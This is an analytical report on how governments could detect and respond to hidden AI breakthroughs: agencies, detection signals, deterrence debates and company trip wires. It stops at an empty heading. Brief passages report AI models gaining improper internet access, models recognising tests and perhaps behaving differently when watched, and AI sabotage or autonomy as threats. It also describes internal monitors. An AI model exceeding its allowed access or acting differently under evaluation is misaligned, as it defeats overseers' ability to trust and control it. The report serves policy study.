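# Government response to an unannounced AI breakthrough: detection, trip wires and the risk of an incident between states

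## What an unannounced AI breakthrough is and which institutions would face it

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software during testing. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). The company kept the model from the public and gave it to a small group of firms so that they could repair their software first.

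An unannounced breakthrough is a large gain in AI capability that its developer, which can be a company or a government, knows about but the public and other states do not. A related term, capability jump, means a gain that is much larger or comes much earlier than observers expected from the trend. An unannounced breakthrough is not always a capability jump, because a company may keep quiet about progress that observers expected around that time. A capability jump can also happen in public.

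Anthropic's Mythos Preview was an unannounced AI breakthrough for a while. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while the head of its testing team said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. Anthropic called this a "striking leap" in its technical report, quoted in Forecast International's *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026). These numbers come from Anthropic, which had not reported at the time how many of the flaws anyone had validated.

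In the study of war and intelligence, a strategic surprise is an event that overturns a state's assumptions and forces it to change how it protects itself. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, a government that puts guards around a data centre and forbids the company to talk about its newest model may only want to stop thieves, but from abroad these steps could look like the start of a weapons programme.

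### Why the developer usually knows first

The people running the tests are nearly always the first to see a new capability, and in the United States most of them work for companies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts this with nuclear technology, where government laboratories led, and with the early internet, which grew out of Pentagon research. According to the report, about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and private firms own almost 94 percent of that. The government therefore has to rely on others to tell it what most of these machines produce.

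The developer may not foresee the gain either. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its skill at breaking software grew out of general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to DeepLearning.AI's April 2026 article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Such a gain is harder for an intelligence service to detect, because the service would normally look for a dedicated project, a budget or a burst of specialist hiring. In this case, the only signs were the model's improvement at programming and a later test result.

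Companies also hold models that they never sell. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its most advanced model, according to NPR's *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its December 2, 2026 encryption warning after private reports from AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

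Egan and her co-authors call AI risk a "public problem in private hands". A handful of companies have most of the technical expertise, and the government is trying to catch up. But the companies lack much of what they would need to judge a discovery's importance for national security, so neither side can make the full assessment alone. Anthropic, for example, has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, because the company lacks the knowledge to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons. Commercial pressure makes sharing information harder. Egan and her co-authors note that Google published a brief description of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation only after more than a month, despite having publicly committed to report on its systems.

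Expert forecasts have been a poor substitute for inside access. In 2022, forecasters and specialists put the chance of an AI winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, but a Google system won it. Most virologists in one survey expected no model to surpass a top virology team on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched top teams in 2025. A government relying on these forecasts would have been years late in both cases. CNAS chose these examples to make a point, and forecasters have surely been too optimistic about other things.

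The CNAS authors want the government to build up three capacities:

- Situational awareness, meaning the ability to detect new capabilities and understand what they imply. The report proposes better funding for government testers, legal protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory information sharing in case the voluntary kind fails.
- Policy agility, meaning the ability to change rules quickly when a risk appears. This would rest on contingency plans and a standing working group across agencies.
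- Incident response, meaning the ability to contain damage, which officials and companies would practise together in tabletop exercises (simulated crises in which participants decide what to do).

When a breakthrough is unannounced, awareness matters most, because officials cannot use a contingency plan for an event they do not know about.

### What makes a technical advance a strategic surprise

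Most advances in AI, including some startling ones, do not force a state to rethink its defences. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) offer a way to identify those that do. Their paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development in or around technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response.

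Their review of past cases yields four criteria for calling an event strategic. The first is who made the advance, since a rival's advance can be strategic even if one's own side got there first. The second is who was surprised. It must be a decision maker responsible for the relevant policy, so surprise among engineers does not count. Third, the event must deeply disrupt at least one domain. Fourth, it must warrant a major response, which they admit makes the label partly a matter of choice. Officials who respond dramatically to an ambiguous test result may therefore turn it into a strategic event, both at home and for anyone watching from abroad.

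The paper also sorts surprises into six categories along the life of a technology. A revolutionary science or technology may emerge. It may arrive at an unexpected time, as the Soviet atomic bomb did in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates. People may find an unintended use for something familiar, as soldiers did with hobby drones. A technology may spread faster than anyone planned for. It may have side effects that appear only decades later, or it may combine with other changes so that the effects cascade. An unannounced AI breakthrough fits best as a surprise of timing. Mythos Preview also partly fits the category of unintended use, since it is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws.

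Langan Riekhof and Lin's main AI example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not build competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers. Papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers, and on a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers would get around the shortage of advanced chips by tailoring their software to the hardware they had.

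The paper also argues that the emergence of a technology is less likely to come as a surprise today, because so much innovation happens in the open. That fits DeepSeek, but it fits much less well when the evidence is a company's own tests on an unreleased model. Scanning journals and patents, as the paper recommends, would probably not have revealed what Mythos Preview could do.

### Five ways a breakthrough could matter

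What such a capability would do to national security depends on what it is. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a leading company announced a coming model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Jim Mitre is a vice president of RAND, an American research organisation, and his testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They list five problems:

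1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives the first state to hold it a decisive advantage, for example a cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defences in one blow.
2. As armed forces adopt AGI widely, it might shift the balance of power between states.
3. It might guide non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. It might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, outside its makers' control.
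5. The race to build it might create a period of instability in which the pursuit of superiority triggers a conflict.

Mitre has also stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to a summary of his remarks in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The obvious conflict is between pursuing a wonder weapon and avoiding instability. A government that rushes to secure a decisive capability first gives its rival a reason to rush too, and secrecy makes it harder for either to know how far ahead or behind it is.

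The list gives no probabilities for these possibilities, but some have become less hypothetical since March 2025. Mythos Preview's output is relevant to the first problem, although finding flaws falls far short of a decisive strike. Huo reported that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after its models gained improper access to the internet, which is at least a small version of the fourth problem.

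### The American institutions

Four American bodies would have the largest formal part in handling a breakthrough, and their roles overlap.

The NSA, the Pentagon's agency for intercepting communications and protecting the government's own, has the strongest formal position. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies run classified tests of models' cyber skills, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", where "frontier" means among the most capable at the time. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Because the access period is timed to a release, it leaves a gap for models that a company intends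 to keep for its own use, though the company can ask for a ruling on a model still under development.

Outside analysts have found other weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

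The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, has more experience with testing. It is the industry's main contact in government, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Five developers now have testing agreements with CAISI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

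Egan and her co-authors wanted CAISI to lead on AI risk across the government. In June 2026, however, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. The change gives more weight to people who understand threats, but it leaves outsiders able to learn and check somewhat less.

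The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the American intelligence agencies, would be responsible for noticing a breakthrough abroad. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs the director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. Since October the current director, Jay Clayton, has also led the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and is expected to look at how companies report AI-related breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters.

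Decisions too large for one agency would normally go to the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries and agency heads, usually led by the national security adviser, prepare options for the president. Its deliberations are secret, so the nearest public picture comes from exercises that simulate them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), for example, describes exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis.

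Nobody outside the government seems to know clearly who would lead its response to a breakthrough. CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* cited sources at the companies who said in August 2026 that the administration had not named a person or organisation in the White House to lead its dealings with them. The Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director were all among those running the effort. Clayton's appointment may have settled some of this, but a company with an alarming test result could still reasonably call any of several offices, and each might handle the result differently.

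### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain divides the work more simply. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country on cyber threats and helps manage serious attacks. The institute would be more likely to recognise a new capability, and the centre would have to work out what it meant for British networks. Most leading developers are American, so both bodies depend on foreign companies' willingness to share.

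China has no exact equivalent of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, comes closest, though it seems to work mainly as a forum and a point of contact for foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Its rules do not cover systems that a developer keeps from the public, so a Chinese company could hold an advanced internal model without going through that process. The Ministry of State Security handles both foreign espionage and counter-intelligence. How word of a breakthrough would travel from a Chinese company to the Communist Party's leadership is much harder to establish from outside.

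In the European Union the closest body is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A developer within the act's scope must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. This duty depends on computing rather than a release date, so the office could in principle learn of a model before its release. The notice would show the size of the training run but little about what the model can do. Member states remain responsible for national security, so their governments and intelligence services would have to respond to a threat.

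### From a test result to a foreign reaction

A breakthrough would reach these institutions through a chain of events, any of which could go wrong. The chain starts with a signal, such as an odd test score, a rise in computing use or a call from a worried employee. The signal may set off a trip wire, an observable condition that officials or companies have agreed in advance should lead to a report, a review or some other response. Analysts then assess whether the gain is real and what someone could do with it. The government acts on their assessment, perhaps by restricting the model or hurrying repairs to its own networks. Disclosure follows, deliberately or through a leak, though it sometimes comes before the assessment is finished. Foreign governments interpret what they can see, which may be the emergency measures but not the reason for them. Their response could range from a telephone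 call to a faster programme of their own or, at worst, sabotage or an attack.

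## Signals by which governments could detect a hidden breakthrough

Governments have seven main ways to learn of an unannounced capability. The developer can tell them, official testers can find it, an employee can report it, or a spy can steal evidence of it. Analysts can also watch data centres and their power use, track what researchers publish and whom companies hire, or work backwards from unexplained effects. These methods differ in how much they reveal and in how much warning time they give, meaning the time between the first usable signal and the point when a response would come too late.

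### Disclosure by the developer

A government can learn more from a company's own disclosures than through any other lawful channel. The company can describe a new model's test scores, how it trained the model and what it does not yet understand about it. It can disclose this as early as it likes, but it also decides what to leave out.

OpenAI has begun to publish measurements of how much its AI agents speed up its research. According to *Research acceleration*, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The company wants such reporting to become compulsory for AI developers.

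Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal research for 11 weeks. METR's report of November 5, 2026 found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The report also revealed three unreleased models from 2026 and one from 2022. Anthropic had finished training the first of the 2026 models in July, at least three months before the public heard of it.

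Those hidden internal models make it very hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

But Anthropic blacked out much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic could still show American officials the full text. A foreign government would have only the public version, and would learn that a rival's leading company was speeding up but not exactly how.

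### Testing before release

Testers examine the model itself, so they depend less on the developer's description of it. They also don't have to wait for a planned release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, conducted in those months, of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

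Testing can give weeks of warning, or more if it starts while a model is still in development. But testers can miss a lot, because they mostly find what they look for. Mythos Preview's main strength was breaking software, although nobody had trained it to do that. A team that tested it only for help with biological weapons would have missed that strength.

Test results can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model. METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, includes an example of each. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of the software projects in a standard programming test would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass it, so a high score can overstate a model's usefulness. In November, METR researchers found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their conduct from tests of their abilities, often because something in the setting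 looks fake. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it, so testers could underestimate what it would do elsewhere.

The largest gap is legal rather than technical. Because testing is voluntary, a developer can keep a model away from officials altogether.

### Insiders who speak up

In November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board to warn it about a discovery called Q*, shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Q* could reportedly solve school-level maths problems, which seemed a modest result. Another outlet's source denied that the board had received such a letter. The project later became known as Strawberry and led to o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024.

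A government that took the report seriously would have had about ten months' warning. It could not have told from the report whether the discovery mattered, which is probably typical of reports from insiders. Insiders can speak very early, but each sees only part of the work, and some have grievances or an interest in making their project sound important.

Employees who could tell a government about a hidden breakthrough have uneven legal protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, protects certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. An employee who knows only that a model is far better than outsiders expect may have no such danger to report, and so may not be protected.

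Leaks can also help outsiders interpret what a company has already announced. After Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to work out how large the jump was and what had caused it. It found no reliable estimates of the computing power behind recent models. Its best clue was leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, larger than Anthropic's previous best.

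### Espionage

A spy with access to a company's network could read internal test results on the day they came in. So without the developer's consent, espionage is in principle the only way for a government to get as much detail as disclosure would provide.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that China can detect a hidden breakthrough more easily than the United States can, because security at American AI companies is "shockingly lax". Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. But many of them release their models openly, and American analysts can study those without spying.

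A spy service can learn only what its sources can reach, and the target can plant false information. Arnold suggests that China might understate its progress to avoid provoking sabotage. The service may also fail to recognize a breakthrough in a stolen document, because an unfamiliar training method may look like any of the many ideas that researchers try and drop.

### Data centres and power use

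Data centres are the hardest part of AI development to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier models require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Satellite images, chip orders and electricity contracts can therefore show where a developer will be able to train large models, often long before training begins.

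They show much less about what happens inside. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An observer would have time to notice a run of that length if they could distinguish it from the chips' other work. By one estimate in the same article, 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power went to running finished models for users.

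The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to how capable it is. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people in February 2025. GPT-5, released that summer, used less computing in its main training stage than GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer. METR was confident that the doubling in pace at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

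Small companies may be even harder to spot. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The training cost about half a million dollars, and satellites would not detect a project that small.

### Changes in publishing and hiring

The best-known case of detection by silence comes from the Second World War. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron striking them, and announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942, Flerov, then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how other physicists had responded.

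He found no response. The leading American nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, which had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because the United States was trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb effort.

He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940, at first under a voluntary scheme, so that German scientists would not learn from them. The signal came more than three years before the first American test, but it showed only that a programme probably existed, not what methods it used or how close it was to success. The letter's effect is also unclear. Soviet spies had sent Moscow details of British bomb research in the autumn of 1941, and their reports probably had more influence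 on the decision by Stalin's government to restart uranium research in September 1942.

Flerov's inference worked because he knew the field well enough to see what was missing, and because fission researchers had published freely until then. The second condition no longer holds for frontier AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 already omitted the model's size, hardware and training method. When companies are silent about nearly everything, an analyst can learn very little from further silence. A sudden change could still be informative, for example if a university group that used to publish every month stopped, or if several specialists in one narrow method all joined the same company and stopped appearing at conferences. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic are arguably a more precise signal than Flerov had, because a rival can see that something specific was worth hiding.

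Hiring is a slower signal and easier to misread. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires. An outsider seeing the job advertisements might suspect that the company had built something frightening, but OpenAI says growth picked up after its response to a security incident in July.

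### Effects in the world

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. On September 3, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected dust on filter papers, as such planes routinely did. One paper was radioactive enough to set off an alert at the Air Force unit that watched for foreign tests. It was the unit's 112th alert, and natural causes had explained the previous 111.

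This time other planes found more. Chemists separated the radioactive elements in the samples and used their known rates of decay to calculate when the elements had formed. The results pointed to a single moment in late August, as expected from an explosion. A leaking reactor would have given a spread of ages, because fission products build up in it over months. A panel of experts under the engineer Vannevar Bush endorsed the finding on September 19, and President Truman announced it on September 23. Two days later, Moscow issued a statement that mentioned blasting for construction work and said it had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947.

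Fallout provided no evidence of a bomb during the years of work before it was finished and exploded. It was still very good evidence, because an atomic explosion produces a mixture of elements that no natural process produces, and the bomb's owner cannot stop the wind from carrying it across borders.

Training an AI model gives outsiders no physical sign of whether the result is a breakthrough or a disappointment. It produces heat, which is the same either way, and a file of numbers, which stays on the developer's machines. The model's abilities become visible only when someone uses it, and the developer decides when that happens and who is watching. The developer can test the model repeatedly without releasing anything an outsider could collect.

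The closest substitute is a change in the rate of discoveries. A sudden run of results from one company could point to a model that it has not released. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had sped them up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user guessed which OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and used the guess to estimate how quickly the company had moved from one generation of models to the next.

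This approach works only for published discoveries. A government that used a new model to find software flaws for its spies would keep the flaws secret, and the victims might see only a rise in successful break-ins, which could have many other causes.

### Whether rivals can see enough for deterrence

The weakness of these channels matters most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A state has to know about the bid in order to sabotage it. Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough, and he identifies four problems:

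1. States would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious measures, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much.
2. Progress may come in bursts. A developer might achieve a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts had worked out what was happening.
3. Development is spread out. At least a dozen American companies or laboratories work on frontier models, some at many sites, and there are more in Europe.
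4. Spying can itself cause escalation. The access that lets a state monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the rival's methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which it is facing.

A government can mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough or miss a real one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, but American analysts conclude that it is racing ahead, and Washington starts to sabotage Chinese projects. In the opposite case, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) before anyone responds. A frightened government that knows it could be making either mistake may decide that attacking is safer than waiting for better information.

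Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, responded to this criticism with Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue mainly that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Without a framework, they say, rivals would know just as little about each other's progress and would have fewer ways to signal alarm before attacking.

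They also think rivals can see more than Arnold suggests, because data centres are conspicuous and poor security leaves most companies' information open to capable states. They say most projections imply that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They want states to add verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

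I would be a mistake to read this reply as a refutation.

It answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it mostly concedes that rivals would have a poor view of each other's progress. The evidence from 2026 also supports Arnold's view of what to watch, since Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case on espionage. If the companies' networks are as vulnerable as both sides of this debate believe, a capable state may already know much more than the public does. Verification could also help, but inspectors would need to find out what the chips have produced as well as where they are.

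### Two recent tests of outside visibility

DeepSeek is one example of outsiders reacting late to public evidence. The company showed a preview of its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024. In December, it published a technical report on its V3 model that described the model's efficient design and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The alarm came only after the full release of R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

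Arnold treats R1 as evidence that states watch the wrong things, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that they cannot detect a breakthrough, because anyone who read the V3 report had about a month's warning.

A developer hiding a breakthrough would not have published the report, and this kind of openness may be declining among leading developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that, by March 2026, outsiders could not download six of the ten highest-ranked models on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences.

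OpenAI provided a test of the opposite kind in November 2026, when it published a record that outsiders could not have compiled. The record concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Developers measure progress at this stage by the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, on text that they have kept out of the training data:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given all earlier tokens)

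Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on a sample of the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the last model.

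METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that something important changed inside OpenAI about nine months before the company published its own measurements. It does not mean that the models' abilities improved seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert loss into ability.

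An attentive analyst could have known that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, but probably not by how much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but traced it to reasoning models rather than to better pretraining. The LessWrong user gw argues that the bend in OpenAI's curve largely fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

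The record has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are rarely comparable. Microsoft, however, used OpenAI's test data with permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

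Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. The figures that IT之家 reports from Kaplan's article show how much this can hide. They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

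| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A spy who had stolen only the loss figures would have taken GPT-4.5 for the breakthrough and seen almost nothing unusual about o3, the strongest of the four models.

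## How a trip wire works and how often it is wrong

Choosing what to watch, such as pretraining loss or test scores, is one of five decisions that go into a trip wire:

1. The indicator is the thing to watch, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill.
2. The threshold is the value at which the indicator counts as an alarm.
3. The observer is whoever takes the measurement.
4. The duty to report settles whom the observer has to tell and how quickly.
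5. The agreed response is what the people who receive the report have undertaken to do.

Companies and lawmakers often settle some parts of a trip wire and leave out the rest. For example, a company can have an excellent test and a clear threshold but no duty to report the result to anyone, or a law can require a report even though nobody has planned how to respond to it.

### A trip wire that fired

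OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a trip wire going off inside the company. OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, for a few days. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, and it told the public the next day.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The indicator combined test scores and expert opinion, and the observer was OpenAI. The company did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, because failing to rule it out was enough.

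OpenAI then tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and said it would have government agencies test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It still called the evidence about Astra preliminary, so the alarm may have been false.

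The company also described a much faster trip wire for its training runs and tests. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This trip wire has all five parts, and it also covers cases where staff are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

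### Company thresholds

A threshold does little to detect a hidden breakthrough unless it covers models that a company has not released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

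Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets different rules for internal use depending on the danger. If a model could help people carry out very damaging cyberattacks, the framework requires protections against misuse before an outside release but not for use by the company's own staff. The company must still guard the model against theft. For models that substantially speed up AI research, the protections also cover high-risk internal uses.

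Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. Staff then assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to correct an alert that triggers too early, but it also lets people raise the threshold because they find the alert inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the April 2026 update, similarly criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

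Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A breakthrough that the company believed it had under control would not meet this condition, however important it was to national security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. They cover help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with new types, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking skill caused the alarm over Mythos Preview.

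The threshold for automated research is the most relevant to a hidden breakthrough. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, automation was plausibly a large part of the cause, and even greater acceleration seemed likely to follow. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power (more hardware combined with better methods) were multiplied by 9 in a normal year, it would be multiplied by 81 in a doubled year.

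Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed. The 30 days start when the company itself makes that determination, so a slow assessment delays the report.

### Reporting duties in law

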